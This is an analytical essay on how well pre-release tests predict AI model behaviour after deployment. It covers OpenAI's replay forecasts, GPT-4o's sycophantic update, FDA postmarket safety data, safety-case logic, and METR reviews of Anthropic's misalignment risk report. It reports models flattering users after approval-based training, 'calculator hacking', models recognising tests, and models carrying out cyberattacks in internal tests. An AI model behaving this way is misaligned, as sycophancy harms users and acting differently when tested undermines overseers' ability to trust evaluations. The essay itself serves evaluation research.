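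To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so these came from differences between the simulation and the live system, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main fault, a difference in how the simulation generated replies. Only later releases can show whether the fix improves the forecasts.

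The order of events affects how much weight the result deserves. The simulation was not significantly better than either the previous rates or the challenging prompts in the forecasts made before the release. The April forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006; chance alone would produce so large an advantage about six times in 1,000). After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Correcting them helped those methods and left the simulation with only a marginal advantage over challenging prompts (p = 0.047). One mistake was a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The researchers reported all three versions, without which nobody outside OpenAI could have judged the forecasts.

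A forecast also has to specify a period, because a model has no single failure rate in deployment. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under the same model than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this.

### Whether the model could tell

Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests, which included coding problems, a mathematics exam and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. It mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests, many of them from users who seemed to be trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. According to OpenAI,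 it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests.

The researchers also looked for reasoning about oversight, such as how someone might grade the reply. It appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from traditional alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

This is good evidence that replays avoid the most obvious clues. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, whereas in an actual forecast a new model would be continuing its predecessor's. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the earlier replies affects how real a conversation looks, so the awareness figures could be higher in that case.

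### Misbehaviour too rare to forecast

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week used ChatGPT in spring 2025. If each sent one message a week, misbehaviour at a rate of 1 in 200,000 would still occur 2,500 times a week.

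Misbehaviour that nobody has thought of is even harder to predict. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, and an audit of real conversations found none. This conclusion depends on the audit noticing anything that happens at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The calculator hacking result is weak support for that, because it is a single detection, made in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour.

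For models that act through tools, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses, so that the unreleased model could not damage live systems. At first, a model that compared real and imitated episodes mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model was given access to the original code and records of past tool use, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The study used this set-up to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI, but it reports no comparison with the model's later behavior, so these forecasts do not add to the count.

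OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of the alignment tests to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

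People without access to a company's records could roughly check its forecasts by replaying public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. About 64% of the time, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less.

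### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through four kinds of checks:

- On standard sets of questions, including those about the model's behaviour, it generally did well.
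- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and OpenAI judged that it met the required standard.
- In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like it.
- Experts who spent time talking to it had mixed views, and some said that it felt slightly off.

None of the tests for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company relied on good test scores despite a few people's unease, and wrote a week later that this "was the wrong call".

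By Sunday, April 27, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The trial was misleading because of what OpenAI measured. It judged the results partly by how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In training the update, it had also begun to reward the model based on these clicks, and it believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, and a bigger trial would only have made that result more certain. The usual explanations for a misleading test don't fit this case well, since the trial used real people with real requests and there is no sign that the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

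Whether the prediction came true depends on what OpenAI was predicting. The trial may have accurately predicted that users would click thumbs-up, but any prediction that the model would behave as OpenAI intended proved false within days. A count of successful predictions means little unless the developer has said beforehand what would count as a failure.

Replaying conversations might have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, since the replies would have been full of it, but only if someone had checked for it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. Two of the 20 behaviours in the later study, encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, closely resemble what went wrong with GPT-4o. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low for both, by factors of 3 and 1.7 respectively.

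The episode is a single failure, so we can't calculate a success rate from it. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. People write long public explanations mainly when launches go badly, so published cases are a biased sample of launches.

### New drugs after approval

Medicine has kept this sort of record for much longer. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it infers from trials that the drug will be acceptably safe for everyone who takes it later. Most of the main trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a particular side effect, its rate could still be as high as 1 in 333, by the rule of three. Trials this short also can't detect harm that takes years to develop.

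*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted three kinds of safety event: withdrawals from the market for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on a drug's label), and public safety communications from the FDA. It found 123 events, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). For half of the affected drugs, the first event came more than about four years after approval.

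Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. In most of the other cases, the FDA learned of a new risk, told doctors about it, and still thought the drug worth having, so the events don't show that a third of the approvals were mistakes. Downing, in Pharmacy Times' *FDA-Approved Drugs Need Continued Safety Monitoring* (2017), interpreted them as showing that the FDA continues to watch drugs after approving them.

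Some warnings also turn out to be unnecessary. The FDA put a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects on Chantix, a drug that helps people stop smoking. In a trial the FDA then required, serious psychiatric problems were about as common with Chantix as with a nicotine patch or a placebo (Racoosin, 2025), and the FDA removed the warning. A warning added after approval can therefore be a mistake itself, rather than a sign that the approval was one. A drug may also have no warnings because nobody has examined it closely.

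The proportion of approved drugs that later face safety action depends heavily on which drugs and outcomes researchers count. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that the FDA had taken safety actions on 23% of 560 drugs it approved from 2001 to 2019. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found a figure of 69% (36 of 52) for cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early on provisional evidence. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) counted only withdrawals for safety reasons, which affected 22 of 528 new drugs in Canada, or 4.2%.

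An estimate of how likely a new cancer drug is to need a safety action should start nearer to 69% than to 23%. The choice is easier than in Ramsey's example of the red-haired men, because there are good reasons to expect trouble with drugs that regulators approve on less evidence. Doernberg and colleagues also found that drugs on the FDA's "breakthrough" route, a faster review for promising treatments, reached their first safety action in about a tenth of the time other drugs took, after adjusting for other differences.

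These percentages can't be applied to language models, but the time it took to get them is relevant. Downing and colleagues could count late harms because most drugs stay in use for many years. OpenAI's data for GPT-5.1 cover less than a month, after which GPT-5.2 replaced it. If frequent use of a chatbot caused a harm that became visible only after four years, the model responsible would have been replaced long before, and developers who score their forecasts two or three weeks after release would miss the harm.

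Drug approval also separates the people who make the prediction from the people who benefit from it. The company runs the trials, but a public agency reviews them and can order another trial years later, as it did with Chantix. In OpenAI's study, one company built the model, made the forecasts, graded the replies and held the data.

### Which predictions have a record

Ramsey held that the rule a person follows determines which cases to count. If the rule is "replay recent conversations with the next model in the series and expect similar rates of misbehaviour", we can now count three releases from one developer, with 20 rates for each. The rule's record is fairly good. Its forecasts are typically off by about half, occasionally very wrong, and most useful when the new model differs noticeably from the old one.

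The 60 rates provide less evidence than 60 independent trials would, because fixing one fault in the simulation could make many of them more accurate at once, and a new ChatGPT feature could make many less accurate. For judging whether the method will work on the next release, the sample size is closer to three, and only for GPT-5.4 did the researchers make forecasts without knowing the outcome. Another developer, with different users and graders, would need to gather its own evidence.

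A wider rule, such as "trust a model that has passed its developer's safety tests", covers many more releases, but hardly anyone has recorded the outcomes in a form we can score. The GPT-4o update would count as one failure among an unknown number of launches.

A record of past forecasts can quickly stop applying when a model gains a new ability, as GPT-6 Astra shows. It was the first OpenAI model to reach what the company calls "Critical" hacking ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were about a chatbot that sometimes lied about its searches. They can support an expectation about how often Astra will do that, but not about what it will do with an ability no earlier model had, because the old conversations contain few situations where a model could have used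 it.

There are almost no catastrophes to count, and even a record with none would be weak evidence about future releases. Suppose developers had released 200 advanced models without a catastrophe. Even if those releases were a fair sample of future ones, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.5% on the risk per release. At that rate, another 50 releases would be slightly more likely than not to include a catastrophe. Past releases are also not a fair sample, because later models can do more damage.

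A developer can sometimes start comparing its predictions about a new kind of model with outcomes before many people depend on the model. OpenAI restricted Astra's use inside the company for an initial period before making it more widely available there as a coding agent. If a developer wrote down in advance how often it expected a model to exceed its permissions during such a period, it would have at least one prediction checked against the outcome before deciding on a public release. That prediction would cover common misbehaviour rather than disasters, and only during cautious use by the company's own staff.

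## Can a safety case close the gap between tests and deployment?

A developer with a new kind of model has few past predictions to count, so it has to argue from other evidence. Engineers in many industries do this with a safety case, which sets out each step from the evidence to the conclusion so that a reviewer can look for weak steps.

British regulators already required safety cases for nuclear sites and hazardous chemical plants when the oil platform Piper Alpha exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that each operator should have to show why its platform was safe, rather than only comply with detailed rules. This became law in 1992.

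Writing a safety case does not guarantee careful reasoning. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who produced the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, when they should have tested whether that record showed it was safe.

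Safety cases for AI usually follow a format called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, such as "the model will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations". Evidence is something people can inspect, such as test results or logs. An argument is the rule for inferring the claim from the evidence. A large case breaks its main claim into smaller and smaller claims until evidence directly supports each of the smallest. A side claim is a stated assumption that must hold for one step to be valid, and a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step.

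### Five kinds of reasoning

Engineers who design a machine to a specification can argue largely by deduction that it is safe if every component is safe and the components fit together as planned. Developers of language models, however, find out what a model can do only after training it. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, therefore argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a case for an AI system needs several kinds of reasoning. The table gives one of their examples of each kind, shortened, with a question a reviewer might ask.

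| Reasoning | Example | A reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | A system without outside network access cannot send out sensitive data | Does it really have no access? |
| Inductive | A new model matches the benchmark scores of models that people have used safely | Do the benchmarks predict safe use? |
| Abductive (inferring the best explanation) | A system kept crashing, engineers traced this to a memory fault, and the crashes stopped after a repair | Could there be another cause? |
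| Statistical | A system's estimated risk score is 0.18, and the organisation's limit is 0.25 | How uncertain is the estimate? |
| Analogical | A diagnostic tool has the same core design as one that hospitals have used safely for two years | Do the differences matter? |

The CSIRO researchers describe two scenarios of inductive generalisation. In the first, two versions of a model have been used safely, so a new version with equally good benchmark scores is inferred to be safe. In the second, a developer finds that an entirely new model scores as well as ChatGPT and Gemini and concludes that it is safe too.

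The new version's predecessors have a track record, but it consists of only two successes. Laplace's rule would give a third success a probability of 3/4. The entirely new model, by contrast, may have nothing in common with ChatGPT except its scores, and the developer has also assumed that ChatGPT is safe. The CSIRO researchers reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often claimed a system was no worse than some baseline without saying how strong the evidence was for the baseline's safety.

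They warn that confidence in an inductive step depends on how representative the test conditions are and how much they cover, and that induction cannot guarantee future behaviour. They want each kind of reasoning to come with a condition that a reviewer can check, and they call this checking "meta-assurance". For an inductive step, the reviewer would still have to check how well the tests match deployment.

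Some safety-case arguments that are classified as deductive also involve induction. In one example, the argument is that a system is incapable of serious harm because its safety training makes it refuse forbidden requests in every scenario that testers tried. A reviewer would want to know whether it also refuses them in untested scenarios.

### Should every step be deductive?

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, the computer scientists who developed Assurance 2.0, want every reasoning step in a safety case to be deductive, so that doubt remains only in the evidence and the stated side claims. They do not think that anyone can prove a system safe.

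Suppose a company finds that its model behaves well in conversations about medicine, law and programming, and concludes that it behaves well in general. The three results strongly suggest that conclusion if the argument is inductive. To make the argument deductive, the company has to add the premise that users will talk about nothing else. Nobody would believe that premise once it was written down, so the company would have to test more subjects or make a narrower claim.

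Bloomfield and Rushby object to inductive steps because nobody can tell how much is missing from them. If some claims "strongly suggest" another, the gap may be tiny or enormous, and in a large case the gaps accumulate unnoticed. A reviewer can check a deductive step simply by asking whether all the supporting claims could be true while the conclusion is false. Any such situation they can describe points to a missing claim. They don't have to judge how convincing the argument feels, which helps because people who have worked on a system for months tend to be easily convinced that it is safe.

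Bloomfield and Rushby accept induction only at the bottom of the safety case, where the argument meets the evidence. There they separate what the testers measured from what the testers wanted to know. For example, "the graders flagged no reply" is a measurement, while "no reply was a serious failure" is a useful claim. To judge whether the measurement supports the claim, they compare how probable the measurement would be if the claim were true and if it were false, much like the likelihood ratio for a clean record.

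The best objection to deductive safety cases is that making a good inference deductive may require a false premise. Norton's inference about bismuth is a good one because samples of an element *generally* melt at the same temperature. To make it deductive, we would need the premise that they *always* do, but sulphur is an exception. Bloomfield and Rushby could replace the false premise with the side claim that bismuth is not one of the exceptions, which a chemist could investigate. This works less well for language models, because nobody has a list of the exceptions. The CSIRO researchers accept that deduction is rigorous but say it needs stable premises and is rarely enough for behaviour that emerges from training.

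A developer can still use the deductive check without being certain of every claim it identifies. It is useful to learn that an argument depends on users never asking about anything new, even if the developer can only call that assumption likely.

### Removing doubts one at a time

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed a different approach in *Eliminative Induction* (2013). A person gains confidence in a claim by ruling out the reasons it might be false, which they call defeaters. For example, someone who flicks a switch may expect the light to come on because it always has before. Under this approach, their confidence would instead come from ruling out a broken bulb, a power failure, or a switch that isn't connected to that light.

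They distinguish three kinds of defeater. One gives a reason to think that a claim is false. Another casts doubt on the evidence, for example because the tester misread a dial. The third casts doubt on the inference by describing how the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is sound. They borrowed the general idea from the philosopher Francis Bacon. They record progress as a pair of numbers, so 2|3 means that someone has ruled out two of three defeaters, not a probability of two-thirds.

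In these terms, the possibility that a model is "saferous" is a defeater. One test under new conditions might remove it, but another 3,000 conversations of the same sort would not weaken it.

If the list of defeaters were complete, removing all of them would establish the claim by deduction. But nobody can show that a list of the ways a language model might fail is complete. A company that has removed all four doubts it thought of has a record of 4|4. If a new employee thinks of a fifth the next day, the record becomes 4|5, although the model hasn't changed. The new record is more accurate, but the change shows that the count depends on which doubts people happen to think of. The count also gives a trivial doubt as much weight as a serious one.

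Identifying a defeater helps the company decide what to test, but removing it usually takes an induction from test results as well. If the doubt is that the model gives dangerous medical advice, the company might run 300 medical conversations. If none contained dangerous advice, and they fairly represented the medical questions users will ask, the rule of three would put the failure rate for such questions below 1%, with 95% confidence.

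Bloomfield and Rushby also encourage reviewers to use defeaters to attack a case, and they want the author to record each attack and its outcome. So in practice the two approaches can be combined, with one used to build the argument and the other to look for what its author forgot.

### A safety case for the 3,000 conversations

From its 3,000 clean conversations, the company wants to conclude that the model will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 10 million conversations it expects after release. Its evidence is that the graders flagged none of the replies. Four side claims are enough to make the argument deductive:

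- *Grading*: if any of the 3,000 replies had been a serious failure, the graders would have flagged it.
- *Sampling*: if the tested system, behaving as it does in tests, would fail in 1 in 1,000 or more of the coming conversations, at least one of the 3,000 replies would have been a failure.
- *Same system*: users will meet the system that the company tested, with the same weights, instructions and tools.
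- *No detection*: the model will not fail more often in real use than it would if the company tested it on the same conversations.

The graders flagged nothing, so if Grading is true, none of the replies was a failure. If Sampling is also true, the tested system would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the coming conversations, as long as it behaved as it does in tests. This limit also applies to the system that users will meet if Same system is true, and to real use if No detection is true. Anyone who accepts the evidence and all four side claims must accept the conclusion.

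The company could easily make the argument valid, because it only had to write down whatever each step needed. The single side claim "any model that passes 3,000 tests will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations" would have been enough. One of the CSIRO examples is nearly as short. Its premises are that a system follows the developer's safety framework and that no system following this framework poses an unacceptable risk, and its conclusion is that this system doesn't either. The argument is valid, but the second premise is as hard to establish as the safety of the system.

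The safety case still relies on induction in its side claims. The sampling claim is true only if next month's users resemble last month's closely enough, and the company must justify that expectation despite Hume's problem of induction. The no-detection claim is about what a model will do when nobody is testing it, and test results are least informative about that.

The company still gains something by dividing its assumptions into four. Engineers can check whether the weights have changed, a statistician can examine the sampling method, and other graders can reread some of the replies. Nobody would know where to begin checking the single side claim. A safety case's usefulness therefore depends on how well its side claims divide the problem into parts that somebody can investigate, and the argument's validity does little to ensure that.

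Barnett and Thiergart give an example of an easily missed side claim. Evaluators who treat a model's failure at a proxy task as evidence that it can't do the dangerous task assume that success at the first is *necessary* for success at the second. But a model acting on its own might find a method that no human would use and that doesn't require the proxy skill.

### What the doubts add up to

Suppose that, after seeing the clean record, the company thinks there is a 5% chance that Grading is false, 5% for Sampling, 10% for Same system and 10% for No detection. If no release has more than one false side claim, then out of 100 releases about which the company knows equally much, 30 (5 + 5 + 10 + 10) have a false side claim, and the argument is sound in the other 70.

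| How the doubts are related | Chance that all four side claims are true |
|---|---|
| No two are ever false together | 70% |
| Independent of each other | 73% |
| False together as often as possible | 90% |

Usually nobody knows how the doubts are related, so a careful developer should assume the worst case and add them. The logician Ernest Adams proved that the doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument is never more than the sum of the doubts about its premises, a rule Bloomfield and Rushby also use. The company can therefore be at least 70% confident in its conclusion.

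The model's chance of failing too often may be lower than 30%, because the conclusion can be true even if a side claim is false. For example, if the company gave the model a web browser, the Same system claim would be false and the argument would no longer support the conclusion. But if the browser caused no failures, the failure rate would still be below 1 in 1,000.

Halving the doubts about Same system and No detection would raise the total from 70% to 80%. Running ten times as many tests would reduce only the doubt about Sampling, and even removing that doubt entirely would raise the total only to 75%.

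The company could also claim only that the model will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations *as long as nobody changes the system*. It would then no longer need Same system as a side claim, and its confidence would be at least 80%. Somebody would have to watch for changes and withdraw the claim when one occurred.

The 5% for Sampling is the company's doubt after seeing a clean record, so it cannot come from the rule of three. The laboratory that tested 1,000 models used tests exactly as good as the company's, but bad models produced 83% of its clean records, so its doubt about Sampling should be 83%.

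This arithmetic weakens large safety cases the most. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind forecasts of future models' capabilities. If a developer had only 5% doubt about each, its confidence that all seven hold could be as low as 65%. They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt high-risk development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. Regulators should apply that threshold to all the assumptions together, because a forecast can be doubtful even if each assumption looks safe.

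### Do the percentages mean anything?

The company's figures of 5% and 10% are guesses, and adding them precisely does not make them more accurate. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. The inventors of a method usually supported it with an example in which it gave a plausible answer. Hardly anyone had tested a method by experiment or against the history of real systems. Graydon and Holloway constructed examples in which the methods gave implausible answers, and concluded that nobody should yet rely on these methods when deciding whether to put a critical system into use.

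Averaging an assessor's confidence in each claim can hide a false claim that the safety case depends on. If a case depends on ten claims, and the assessor is 95% sure of nine and certain that the tenth is false, the average is still 85.5%, even if the false claim is as critical as that the brakes work. Adding the doubts avoids this mistake, because a single doubt of 100% reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero.

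But adding up doubts rewards careless authors. If the company had never thought of test detection, it would have listed three side claims and reported 80% instead of 70%, even though its argument would have been weaker. A reviewer should therefore look for missing side claims before looking at the total.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument about whether people could misuse an AI model for cyberattacks. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, but trying to do so improved the argument. People who have to choose between 5% and 20% often discover that they disagree about what a claim means.

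Barrett and colleagues also proposed a way to make the estimates easier to reproduce. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see each other's reasons, and revise, by using language models in place of the experts. Other people can repeat the exercise cheaply and read all the reasoning. But the models could give the same wrong answer each time, especially if they share a misconception about systems like themselves.

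On Ramsey's account, a figure like 10% is right if it matches the proportion of cases in which claims of that kind, reached in that way, turn out false. A grader's error rate comes close to this ideal, because the company can have experts reread a sample of replies and count the misses. The figure for No detection is much further from it, because nobody has a set of past models for which they know the answer, yet the two figures look equally reliable in the company's sum.

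### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

Developers have begun to publish arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, which considers whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful aims of their own. It presents a core argument and eight numbered claims, which in simplified form are:

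1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment and from the context-dependent kind.
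6. They are somewhat likely to prevent it from the pervasive kind.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone has engineered deliberately is low.

The argument uses words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", so it is not a deductive argument of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby want. The rest of the argument depends on a side claim, Claim 7, which is the hardest to check because it is true only if nobody has overlooked anything important.

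Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad models, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. None of these supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely" on its own, and two support only "somewhat unlikely", yet Anthropic concludes "very unlikely". This can be reasonable because separate lines of evidence for one claim can strengthen each other, whereas doubts add up when an argument needs all its premises.

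The four lines of evidence strengthen the safety case more if they are independent. Suppose someone starts out thinking hidden misalignment is as likely as not, and each line of evidence alone would lower the probability to 25%. If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 1.2%. If all four reflect a single underlying fact, it stays at 25%. Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably comes partly from testing them much as it tests the current ones, so a kind of misalignment that escapes the tests could make both that experience and the current test results look good.

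The limitations the report lists resemble unresolved defeaters. Models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. They might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. Business Standard reports that Anthropic also thinks models may understand its monitoring better than researchers realise. A single mistake about what models notice could therefore weaken both the evidence that they behave well and the evidence that Anthropic would catch them if they didn't.

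According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic estimated in February that the risk of a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions was "very low". In August it raised this to "low", citing incidents in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. It is a good sign that Anthropic changed its rating in response to evidence, but the incidents also show that the argument behind the February estimate gave readers too much confidence.

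Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

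This difference matters for the next model. The same training and close monitoring might also keep a more capable model safe, but an argument that a model can't yet cause a catastrophe weakens as models become more capable. METR's grounds for July's conclusion therefore give little support to the same conclusion about a much more capable successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods would miss it, the report might have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model, and its argument would be weak evidence, like a test that both good and bad models pass. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read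 only the public version would have been too confident in the claims that depend on monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could find gaps in the argument but could not check most of the evidence themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

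METR has previously accepted a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in an important field.

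That last reason is also an induction from a clean record, in this case of use after release. It is probably a good reason, because people would likely notice and report such a striking ability. But a developer could not have used it when deciding whether to release the model.

In another review, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) warned that awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment and that some misbehaviour had gone unnoticed. By August, Anthropic was listing test awareness among its own limitations, which acknowledged the defeater but did not remove it.

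Reviewers with more access can raise more specific disagreements. Anthropic supplied extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. SiliconANGLE describes this threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to help. In August, Anthropic had said that its models had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before.

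### What Wittgenstein and Ramsey would accept

The company's argument meets the standard Wittgenstein set for inference in the *Tractatus*. A reader who grants the four side claims needs no law of induction to reach the conclusion and can check the reasoning without knowing anything about language models.

The side claims don't meet the standard. Sampling and No detection are partly about future conversations, so last month's records don't entail them. If asked to prove them, the company would offer more evidence, supported by more side claims, and would eventually have to stop. The early Wittgenstein would have called the claim it stopped at a hypothesis. The later Wittgenstein would have been less troubled, since he thought that every justification ends somewhere. But he also thought that people have standards for when it is reasonable to stop, and the standards for language models are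 still in dispute. METR and Anthropic could therefore agree on a conclusion but disagree about whether anyone had given adequate reasons for it.

Ramsey would have been interested in the side claims for a different reason. Each comes from a habit of inference, such as trusting that this month's users resemble last month's, or that graders notice serious failures. An ordinary announcement that a model has passed its tests leaves these habits unstated. A safety case states them, so we at least know what to count, but stating them does not show how often they lead to true conclusions.

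Few people who write safety cases later count how often their claims held. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* reviewed earlier studies and found that no more than about a tenth linked claims about a system to monitoring of its later use. The company could keep such a count for most of its side claims. After a year of monthly releases, it could compare the expected mix of conversations with the real one for each of the 12 releases, reread a sample of graded replies, and check whether anyone had changed the system after testing. If someone had changed it after six of the 12 releases, a doubt of 10% about the Same system claim would have been far too low. The No detection claim would be the hardest to score, because the company would need to know how the model would have behaved if the same conversation had been a test it could not recognise as a test.
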